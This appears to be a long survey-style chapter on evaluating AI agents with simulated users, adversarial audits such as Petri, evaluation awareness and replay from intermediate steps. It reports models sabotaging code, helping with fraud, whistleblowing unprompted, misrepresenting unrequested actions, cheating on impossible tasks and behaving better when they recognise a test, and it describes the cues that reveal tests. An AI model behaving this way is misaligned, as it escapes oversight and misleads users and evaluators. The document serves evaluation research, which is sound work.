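The scenario component σ²_s measures how much scenarios differ in difficulty, and σ²_p measures how much personas do. The interaction σ²_sp covers combinations that are unusually hard or easy, such as an impatient customer with a complicated exchange. The residual σ²_e is the variation that remains when the same persona repeats the same scenario.

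Take components of 0.08, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12. These are illustrative, but they add up to 0.23, the variance of a pass-or-fail score with a success rate of about 64%. With eight personas, the evaluator could run 50 scenarios four times or 200 scenarios once:

| Source | Component | 50 scenarios, four runs each | 200 scenarios, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.08 | 0.001600 | 0.000400 |
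| Persona | 0.01 | 0.001250 | 0.001250 |
| Interaction | 0.02 | 0.000050 | 0.000013 |
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.000075 | 0.000075 |
| Standard error of the mean | | 0.055 | 0.042 |

Both plans use 1,600 runs, but the one with more scenarios has the smaller error. The residual is the largest component, but it adds little to the error after 1,600 runs. Most of the uncertainty in the first plan comes from using only 50 scenarios, and running the same scenarios again can't reduce that part.

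In the second plan, the largest source of error is having only eight personas. Using 16 personas and 100 scenarios, once each, would lower the standard error slightly further, to 0.039. If the evaluator cares only about these eight personas, not a wider population, the persona term disappears and the standard errors of the two original plans fall to 0.042 and 0.022.

The best division depends on the actual variance components, which evaluators have to estimate from their own runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It also uses 64 trials per question to show how much individual results vary. In the example above, differences between scenarios account for 0.08 of the total variance of 0.23, so the intraclass correlation is about 35%.

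*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* reports a 15.8-point range in goal achievement between groups of users, which gives a rough guide to the variance between personas. If the group averages were spread evenly across that range, their variance would be about 0.002, a fifth of the figure assumed here, though individual personas within a group could differ more.

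Some repeats are still necessary to separate the interaction from the residual and to estimate pass^k for a particular scenario and persona. A sensible compromise is to run most scenarios once and repeat a random subset several times.

### Comparing two agents

If two agents face the same scenarios, personas and starting databases, the evaluator can compare them scenario by scenario. Scenarios that are easy or hard for both agents then cancel out. The variance of the difference between their scores is

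Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is usually positive because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Suppose the old agent solves 140 of 200 scenarios and the new one solves 154, an improvement of seven percentage points. The new agent solves 24 scenarios that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved. If the evaluator treats the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points, and the improvement could easily be chance. Pairing the two agents' results on each scenario reduces the standard error to 2.9 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. If each scenario runs several times, the evaluator should average those runs before comparing the agents, so that four runs of one scenario don't count as four scenarios.

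Detecting small improvements still takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference takes about nine complete runs of the 500 coding issues per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These figures are for an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, with typical variation between runs. The calculation covers only repeats on the same issues, so a difference found this way might not hold on another set.

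### When no run fails

An agent that passes every test run may still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, and after 10,000 it could be 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million conversations. Evaluators need other methods to forecast much rarer misbehaviour.

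The runs also have to be independent. Three hundred runs of the same ten scenarios are far less reassuring than one run of each of 300 different scenarios, because repeating the same ten can't reveal a failure that occurs only in other scenarios.

More runs also don't reduce a simulator's bias, such as the shift of almost nine points between customer models that Seshadri and colleagues found. Suppose an agent succeeds with 60% of real customers and 66% of simulated ones. After 100 independent runs, the evaluator would typically report 66% with a 95% interval from 57% to 75%, which includes the real rate of 60%. After 10,000 runs, the interval would be 65% to 67%, which excludes it. At that point, even a small sample of conversations with real customers would be more useful than another 10,000 runs.

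## Simulations that search for harmful behaviour

If an agent does serious harm in four of every million conversations, 10,000 ordinary test runs have about a 4% chance of including even one case. Evaluators concerned with such harms therefore search for the conditions that produce them instead of imitating typical traffic.

Let f_s be the chance that the agent does harm in scenario s, and p_s the share of real episodes in which that scenario comes up. The rate of harm in deployment is

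V = Σ p_s f_s.

A search replaces p_s with its own weights, w_s, which favour scenarios where f_s is high. Suppose one situation comes up in one conversation in 100,000, and the agent does harm in 40% of those conversations and in no others. The agent then does harm in four conversations per million. An evaluator who thinks of the situation and runs it 100 times will see about 40 failures. The 40% is correct for that situation, but converting it into a deployment rate requires p_s, which nobody knows for an invented scenario.

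Searchers also tend to keep the worst of several attempts, which inflates the reported failure rate, just as pass@k exceeds the success rate of a single run. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt, it has about a 34% chance of failing at least once in eight independent attempts.

### How Petri runs an audit

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source program for this kind of search. It uses three language models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. One of Anthropic's case studies, on whether agents report wrongdoing by their employers, shows how the three models work together.

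1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a description in ordinary prose of the situation to explore. In this case, the target works as an autonomous agent inside a fictional organization and comes across evidence of misconduct.
2. The auditor reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes the target's system prompt, which sets out the agent's job and powers, and invents tools for it, such as one for reading files and one for sending email.
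3. Playing the user, the auditor asks for something routine, such as a summary of some documents for tomorrow's meeting.
4. The target replies or calls a tool. When it calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The evidence of wrongdoing sits deep in a large set of notes and emails.
5. The auditor adapts to what the target does. It can send another message, write the opening words of the target's next reply, or roll the conversation back and try another approach.
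6. When the conversation ends, the judge scores the transcript on many dimensions, including deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. Researchers then read the transcripts with the worst scores.

No email leaves the simulation, so the target can misbehave without hurting anyone. But the tools have all the weaknesses of imitated tools, and the auditor has a different job from the simulated customers in the mock shop. The simulator playing Yusuf Rossi only had to try to get his keyboard and thermostat exchanged, whereas a Petri auditor is told which misbehaviour the researcher is interested in and steers the target towards it. The auditor also improvises the environment anew in each run, so two runs of one seed are not strictly the same test.

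### The first audits

In the October 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On overall misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best, at about 0.15, while GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two Gemini 2.5 models scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Scores for deception towards the user were much lower for every model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at about 0.07.

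Besides ranking models, such a search can help identify what affects a behaviour. In the whistleblowing case, several models tried to disclose the wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time for seven models. Removing the agent's explicit freedom to act independently generally reduced whistleblowing the most. GPT-5's score, already the lowest, fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Scores also fell, by smaller and more varied amounts, when the organization's leaders were not complicit.

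Some models even tried to report organizations for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they were following a familiar story about corporate wrongdoing more than weighing the harm. If so, the audit partly measured how models respond to that kind of story. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to email would want to know about this behaviour.

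Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, including scenarios in which several agents could collude. Each target went through every seed twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts. Using several auditors and judges makes the result depend less on any one model's quirks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking a significant step nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it when the user asked, a pattern that appears only over several turns.

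Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour being scored. Adding more seeds about fraud would raise the average score for fraud even if the model stayed the same.

Petri covers many behaviours with a few seeds each. Anthropic's other open-source tool, Bloom, generates scenarios for one named behaviour and examines it in more depth. Such a tool can show which circumstances bring out a behaviour, but the failure rates it measures still depend on the scenarios it generates. Anthropic built Bloom into the third version of Petri and, with that version, handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company would control a test that compares companies' models.

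### Vulnerable users

Some harms build up over a conversation without a single bad reply. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio. The agent first tells him that this must be frightening, later agrees that the timing of the broadcasts is odd, and finally helps him log them in a table. If each reply raised his conviction by three points on a scale of 100, none would stand out, but after 20 replies his conviction would have risen from 20 (mild suspicion) to 80 (near certainty).

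To simulate him, an evaluator has to specify what he believes, how firmly he believes it at the start, and how his belief changes in response to the agent. That change largely determines the result. A careful agent will look harmful if the simulated user grows more convinced whatever it writes, and a careless agent will look safe if he drops the idea at the first gentle doubt. The same applies to how despair deepens or eases in a simulated user in a mental-health crisis. Clinicians are better placed than a language model to judge whether such changes are plausible, and whether a warm reply supports the user or makes the problem worse.

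Petri's judge scores every transcript for encouragement of user delusion. In the pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 3 had the highest averages, at 0.022 to 0.025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at about 0.002. Most of the 111 scenarios concern other things, such as shutdown or fraud, so these averages don't show how often a model encourages delusions when it has the opportunity. A model that fully encouraged the user's delusion in three scenarios, and had no opportunity in the rest, would average 0.027.

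Later audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues found a related weakness in recent models. They made Petri's conversations less blunt and more gradual, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 tended to accept a sympathetic user's view after the user pushed back only once. A person with a growing delusion is likely to push back many more times than that.

Simulated people may also change their minds more or less than real people would. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. A version trained only to be helpful scored within the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated.

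### How a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some definitions, such as the one in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also require the model to change its behaviour as a result. It is better to keep recognition and behaviour change separate, because a model that recognizes a test but behaves as it otherwise would does not distort the result.

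A stilted simulated user can reveal to a model that it is being tested. During one audit on political topics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected that people don't change their minds in this way and told the simulated user, "I think you're testing me." Fortune (2025) reported that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment. The problem was bad enough with Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Anthropic did not trust those results to represent behaviour in similar real situations, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Willison (2025).

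Tool outputs can also reveal that a scenario is a test, such as when a file's contents contradict an earlier listing or an incriminating email is the first thing in the inbox. Anthropic calls these cues environment-driven. Task-driven cues come from the scenario itself, such as an agent having unusual authority and access to secrets. A better simulator can remove most environment-driven cues, but removing task-driven cues may also remove the conditions the researcher wanted to test.

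Petri 2.0 addressed the environment-driven cues in two ways. A classifier checked each of the auditor's moves and sent implausible ones back to be rewritten. The developers also revised the seeds, adding specific names and places and making the opportunity to misbehave appear later and less obviously. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which the target showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. But several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some had not noticed the opportunity to misbehave, which can itself lower a model's score.

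These figures count only awareness that a model puts into words, so they are a lower bound. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) instead uses a "realism win rate". As in OpenAI's check on its simulated coding sessions, a judge model compares a simulated transcript with a real one. The win rate is how often the judge takes the simulated transcript for the real one. This measure also has faults, since the same transcript can win or lose depending on whether the judge sees it first or second.

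Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work from. This raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in 50 audits where the target had to fix a bug but one test was impossible to pass. In a scenario where the target learned that it would be shut down and could prevent it, the same materials left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%.

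Dish, the Petri add-on that Ahlqvist and colleagues used, runs agents inside the real Claude Code software. Meridian Labs explains that this software supplies its own system prompt and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. The auditor still has to write the user's messages, however. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual prompts were hard to tell from real ones, but giving it to a Petri auditor did not make long audits for sycophancy more realistic. Even when each message is convincing, the conversation may not develop as a real one would.

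Real conversations can also look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with one another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged those with harmful requests least realistic, those with users in unusual or vulnerable situations somewhat more realistic, and ordinary coding sessions most realistic. Some suspicion will therefore remain however good the simulation is. A model might also mistake a conversation with a person in real distress, like the users in the previous section, for a test.

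### What greater realism changes

If models behaved well only because they recognized tests, more realistic simulations should reveal more misbehaviour. The evidence is mixed. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible coding tasks, even though the simulations were much more realistic. But the judge still identified the audit about two times in three, so a model that changes its behaviour only when almost sure it is in deployment would not have done so in these tests.

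Ahlqvist and colleagues also used 149 Petri seeds and four newer target models to test revising the auditor's moves in response to the target's criticism.

| Target | Realism win rate, standard Petri | After criticism and revision | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

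Ahlqvist and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests that the first three models differed from GPT-5.5 because the models have different weaknesses, not because the first three had been on their best behaviour. The revisions made the conversations longer and less overt for every target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused sudden harmful requests but often went along with harm introduced gradually during routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its own reasoning. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come largely from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined those three conditions.

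So the revisions changed the test itself as well as how recognizable it was. GPT-5.5's audits also strayed furthest from their seeds. Their score for staying on the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73, although the model's concerning behaviour dropped even in audits that kept to the seed. Since the models' results moved in opposite directions, even a comparison between models on the same seeds depends on how the auditor acts them out.

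A similar tool, Gram, was used to test Gemini agents for sabotage, and the result was like GPT-5.5's. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that measured sabotage fell to near zero when the environments were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changes were made together, it is hard to tell how much of the earlier sabotage was a response to the nudges.

Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or compared statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models and found little effect on the models' behaviour. In contrast, Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that reducing evaluation awareness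 increased misaligned behaviour.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect of test awareness on behaviour may be growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a coding environment with a tempting shortcut, and compared runs with and without a line in the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rates for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also a much plainer signal than an odd phrase from a simulated user. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and such a drop would make an agent look safer in tests than in use.

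Companies' own reports do not establish how large the problem is. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports much more verbalized evaluation awareness than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects" so far. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results in the GPT-6 Astra card.

Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for unexpressed awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The judge gave 43% of the audit transcripts a score of 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means that the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the figure doesn't show whether the choice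 became safer, or by how much. The audit results would still hold if most of those choices were trivial, but they would seriously understate the risk if the choices included decisions not to deceive the user. Running the same scenarios with the awareness suppressed, and publishing the difference in behaviour, would help to settle this.

### What a provoked failure is worth

Adversarial search is useful because even rare harmful behaviour occurs often at scale. If four conversations in a million were harmful, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 40 harmful ones a day, and its developer would much rather find the first in a simulation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs and found cases of sabotaged code, help with fraud, deliberate mislabelling and coaching of whistleblowers.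 A developer can use such a transcript to start working on the cause without knowing how often the behaviour would occur.

Enough pressure may produce a failure that no real user would ever see. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and roll back freely, which produced a median of five to nine branches per audit for the three models they tested. The most concerning branch was worse than what the more realistic method had elicited on average, but it was also far less realistic. They still recommend this kind of search for current models if the aim is to elicit as much misbehaviour as possible, because they think these models rarely game tests, but they favour realism for a model that might.

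The objection is strongest for scenarios like the sugar in the candy, where the model seems to be continuing a story the auditor started. It is weaker for Sonnet 4.6's tendency to go along with harm during routine work, which became more common as the simulation became more realistic. An evaluator can tell these two kinds of failure apart by removing the artificial elements one at a time, as Anthropic did with whistleblowing, and checking whether the failure remains. If it disappears when the agent no longer has unrestricted autonomy, the company knows to withhold that permission.

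A search that finds no harmful behaviour is harder to interpret than one that does. The agent may be safe, or the auditor may have failed to try the right scenarios, made the opportunity to misbehave too hard to notice, or revealed that the scenario was a test.

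## Rerunning an agent from an intermediate step

A single transcript of a failed or harmful run doesn't show whether the agent would do the same thing again from the same point, or which earlier step made the difference. To find out, the evaluator can rerun the agent from an intermediate step.

In Rossi's episode, the obvious place to return to is the moment before the agent exchanged the keyboard. The prefix up to that point contains his request for "a couple of exchanges", the agent's lookups, its offer and his consent. From there, the evaluator has four options:

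| Kind of rerun | What changes | What it can answer about Rossi's episode |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the record | Nothing | Does the restored shop return the recorded results? |
| Resample | The same agent chooses its next action again | How often does this agent exchange only the keyboard? |
| Edit one step | An action, a tool result or a message | Would a reminder to list every item have saved the exchange? |
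| Swap the agent | A different model continues | Would a newer model have asked about other items? |

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides editing into three operations: forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, and changing the history that the agent reads. The evaluator should avoid mixing them by accident. After forcing a new action, the evaluator has to execute it and use the real result. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that inventing a plausible result measures the effect of a different observation instead of a different action.

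Removing a step is usually a poor test. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal because it puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. If an evaluator cut the stock lookup from Rossi's record, the agent would appear to have quoted prices it had never seen. Resampling the step instead produces a history the agent could have had.

### Restoring the state

A faithful rerun needs more than the transcript. The evaluator has to restore:

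- the agent's context and memory, including any notes it keeps outside the conversation
- the environment, such as databases, files and running programs
- the simulated user's private state, meaning the goal, the persona and any checklist or agenda of what remains to be done
- the clock, the random number generators and whatever the agent can reach in outside services

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured what happens when a system restores only some of this. They built AgentRewind to help agents recover during a task, not to test them. It saves the agent's context together with its workspace files each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a written summary of the failed attempt.

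GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks without rewinding, and on 87.8% with both its context and files rewound. Rewinding only the context lowered success to 43.9%, while rewinding only the files gave 65.9%.

The 43.9% success rate is well below the rate without rewinding. An agent whose context describes files that have since changed apparently does worse than one that continues from its own mistakes. An evaluator who shortens the transcript but forgets to reset the database creates the same mismatch in every rerun, and could easily blame the agent for the resulting failures.

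A test rerun should show what the agent does when it knows only the prefix, so the summary of the failed attempt must be removed. Notes in a separate memory can leak the same information. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* that claims from an abandoned branch may no longer hold once the environment is restored to an earlier state. For example, a note that the agent has already moved a file would be wrong if the rollback undid the move.

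A restored environment can behave differently from the original even when their hashes, or digital fingerprints, match. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored them with matching hashes. They ran a fixed procedure from each restored state, without a language model, and compared the result with the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations diverged from the original. At a 20% failure rate, 20 did. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that decided which calls failed, and restoring it removed every difference.

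Comparing the restored copies with one another would have missed this fault, because the five copies of each state all started from the same wrong position and so always agreed. The check has to compare them with the original run or an independent reconstruction of it.

An evaluator who wants to know what would have happened in one particular run needs the same tool failures to recur, but new random failures work just as well for estimating an average over many reruns, as long as they occur at the right rate. The final scores in this experiment never differed, but it used a fixed procedure that retried failed calls, and a real agent might have reacted differently to the failures.

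Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested replay on 71 recorded failures in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They ran the recorded code again and compared the printed output, the database changes and the final verdict with the originals. All three matched in 42 cases under the declared settings, and in 68 when they also reset the random generator before every interaction. Most of the mismatches were differences in the text of login tokens. When they compared only the database changes and the verdict, 66 cases matched under the declared settings and 70 with the resets. But a live agent also reads the printed output, so it may respond to a different token.

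Passing all three checks doesn't guarantee that two copies will behave alike afterwards. Two restored copies of a run with 20 logins passed, although every login had produced the same token in one copy and a new token in the other. In both copies, Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the first one. The change failed in the copy with a single token, because the logout had cancelled that token, but succeeded in the other.

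*ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a state by executing every recorded action from the beginning and checking that each result matches the record byte for byte. This takes longer than loading a snapshot and requires a deterministic environment, but it catches any visible difference before the evaluator changes anything. A rerun from step t then goes as follows:

```
repeat n times:
    reset the environment, clock and random generators
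    for each recorded step before t:
        execute the recorded action
        stop if the result differs from the record
    load the agent's context and memory as of step t
    load the simulated user's private state as of step t
    if testing a particular action:
        execute it and give the agent the real result
    let the agent and user continue to the end
    score the new trajectory x with R(x)
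report the average score
```

The shortened record must not end with a tool call that has no result. The agent and simulated user also need fresh random draws after step t in each rerun, or all n reruns may be the same.

### The value of a prefix

The value of a prefix h is the expected outcome of runs that continue from it:

V(h) = E[R(x) | h].

If the next action after h is a, the expected value of R(x) is Q(h, a) = E[R(x) | h, a]. When a is the recorded action, its effect is Q(h, a) − V(h), the expected R(x) of runs that continue after a minus that of runs in which the agent chooses again at h.

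Take the coding agent that has to fix a program exporting dates a day early. Suppose it moved the timezone conversion into a new file and eventually failed. The evaluator reruns it 20 times from just before that edit, and 16 of the runs succeed. Of 20 reruns from just after the edit, 5 succeed. The estimated effect of the edit is

5/20 − 16/20 = .25 − .80 = −.55,

with a standard error of

√(.80 × .20/20 + .25 × .75/20) ≈ .13.

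The 95% confidence interval is about −.81 to −.29. The edit clearly hurt performance, but 20 runs on each side are too few to estimate precisely by how much. Smaller effects take far more runs to detect: with success rates near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points requires about 390 reruns on each side. In Rossi's case, the evaluator needs no reruns after the exchange. The shop has no tool for undoing it, so the value of that prefix is 0.

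The −.55 compares the edit with what the agent usually does at that point, which may include making the same edit:

V(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Q(h, a).

If the agent repeats the edit in 20% of the reruns from before the step, the other reruns must succeed about 94% of the time for the overall average to be 80%. Compared with those other reruns, the edit lowers the success rate by about 69 percentage points. An evaluator should report how often the agent repeats the action, because if the agent takes a disastrous action almost every time, the success rate after that action will barely differ from the average over all reruns from before it.

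Prefix values also separate the agent's decisions from the responses it received. Over a whole trajectory, from the start h₀ to the end,

R(x) − V(h₀) = Σₜ [Q(hₜ, aₜ) − V(hₜ)] + Σₜ [V(hₜ₊₁) − Q(hₜ, aₜ)].

The left side is how much better or worse the run went than expected. The first sum is the contribution of the agent's actions, and the second is the contribution of what the user and the tools sent back. If a tool times out at a bad moment or the user hangs up early, a run can fail even when the first sum is close to zero.

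Estimating every term takes many reruns. Rossi's agent took 14 actions, so even 20 reruns from before each one would require 280 continuations. Testing that many steps can also produce false alarms. If no step had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, 14 independent tests would have about an even chance of flagging at least one step. The evaluator should rerun the most suspicious step with fresh samples before reporting its effect.

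An auditor such as Petri's can roll a conversation back to make several attempts from the same long build-up. This removes the abandoned branch from the target model's context, but the auditor still has a record of what it tried. To measure how often the target misbehaves from a given point, the evaluator can keep the conversation fixed up to just before the harmful act and resample the target from there. If the target repeats the act in 3 of 50 reruns, the estimated rate from that point is 6%.

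### Trying a different action

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use reruns to train coding agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final outcomes gives every step of a trajectory the same credit for success or failure. Their method picks up to four steps in each finished trajectory, restores the code to its state before each of them, and has the agent take a different action and continue to the end. The credit for the recorded action is

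R(x) − R(x′),

where x is the recorded trajectory and x′ is the new one. In one example, the agent read a test file at turn 3 and went on to fix the bug. In the rerun it read the documentation instead and failed, so reading the test file received a credit of 1.

A single pair like this is weak evidence about any one step. If the recorded action leads to success 25% of the time and the alternative 80%, then 40% of such pairs will show no difference or favor the recorded action. Training can tolerate this because it combines up to 96,000 pairs, but someone diagnosing one failed run needs to continue it repeatedly from each action.

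A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method solved 41.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Ordinary training reached 36.4% with the same number of original trajectories, and 36.7% when it ran for the same 40 hours on the same eight GPUs. The equal-time comparison is fairer because reruns took 133 of the method's 321 GPU-hours. On two other sets of coding issues, the method beat ordinary training by 4.8 and 4.7 points, but those comparisons did not match training time.

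To test whether the gain came simply from seeing more runs, Li and colleagues trained another version that made the same kind of reruns but replaced a recorded trajectory whenever a rerun did better. When each method used the same, reduced amount of computing, this version reached 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for the original method and 33.3% for ordinary training. The differences between outcomes therefore seem to carry useful information about individual steps, although an agent's higher score after training is only indirect evidence of that.

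The method also depends on reliable, low-overhead restoration. In a smaller test with one training run per setting, it led ordinary training by 2.8 points at the normal overhead for restoring and replaying. The lead fell to 1.4 points when that overhead doubled and disappeared when it quadrupled. Li and colleagues also excluded tasks whose tests gave different results across three runs of the known correct fix, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one source and 9.4% from the other.

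Averaging these differences does not give the effect of a typical step, because the method chooses its steps from the finished trajectory. It ranks them by how uncertain the agent was and whether the action was likely to change something, then takes the top four. Whether it picks an early step therefore depends on what happened later.

Suppose half of all runs succeed whatever the agent does at step 5. Successful runs contain fewer uncertain steps after step 5 than failed runs do, so step 5 is among the four most uncertain steps in 90% of successful runs but only 30% of failed ones. Among the trajectories where the method selects step 5, 75% succeeded (0.45 out of 0.60). Reruns with a different action at that step still succeed 50% of the time, so the original action appears to raise success by 25 points even though it has no effect.

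Li and colleagues prove that their comparison is unbiased for a step fixed in advance, and acknowledge that their selection rule reweights the steps. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using only the prefix to choose steps, for example by always testing the first action that changes the database. The evaluator can also run a new continuation from the recorded action instead of reusing the recorded outcome. This gives an unbiased estimate of the effect at each chosen step, but the average still describes only the kinds of step that the rule selects.

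### Deleting one document

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, edited tool results on a large scale. Their agent, built on a small Qwen model, answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. In runs of more than one turn, they took each document the agent had read, deleted it from the search results and reran everything that followed. They combined the resulting changes in the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns into one score.

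The researchers wanted to know whether a document that helps an agent would also, by itself, help a model answer the question. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early search result included the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model couldn't answer the question from that document, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

Across 23,322 deletions, the correlation between the two kinds of usefulness was −0.026, practically zero. The median deletion had no effect on the answer, the next search or the number of turns. In 35.7% of cases, deleting a document hurt the run on balance even though the document had no value by itself. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues caution that this percentage adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of the documents had any value by themselves, so two unrelated measures would have produced 35.6%.

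The study also has no control deletions, which makes the 35.7% hard to interpret. Removing any document changes the agent's prompt, and small changes to a prompt can change the rest of a run. Deletions lengthened runs by 0.13 turns on average. They improved answers only very slightly on average because harmful and helpful effects almost cancelled out, as one would expect if many of the changes were arbitrary. Such noise would also weaken the correlation. Deleting documents that are plainly irrelevant to the question would show how much of the effect comes from changing the prompt.

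The Lingle example is still convincing because the agent's next search shows the mechanism. More generally, names and other entities that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers often ask a language model to read the transcript of a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a dataset for testing this, with annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to Shah, the best methods identify the right step only about 14% of the time.

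The labels are part of the problem. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the human label uncertain in 14. In one case, the agents had made four separate attempts, and each could contain its own decisive mistake. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

The dataset defines a decisive error as a step where replacing the wrong action with a correct one would have made the run succeed. Ma and colleagues test this by rerunning failed attempts from a suspected step. A language model selects the step and rewrites the plan or instruction given there, and the agents continue from the edited version. In the main tests, this turned 18% to 28% of the failed attempts into successes and confirmed or ruled out 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. A failed rerun rules out a cause only if the agents followed the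 edit.

A rerun can also succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If the agent would recover 25% of the time with no change, five useless replacements would have a 76% chance of producing at least one success, which would wrongly mark the step as responsible.

*ReplayRCA* deals with this by adding a placebo. It restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the run continue with fresh samples. The effect of a replacement a′ is

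E[R(x) | h, a′] − E[R(x) | h, a].

If the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 reruns with the replacement action and 5 of 20 with the original, the improvement is 35 percentage points. The reruns with the original action serve as a placebo, accounting for both the agent's own chance of recovery and any effect of restarting it.

Even a large improvement after rewriting an instruction doesn't prove that the original step was a mistake, because the new instruction may contain a hint that would have helped at any step. The evaluator can test this by inserting the same hint at a different step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a tool, REFLECT, that includes this control.

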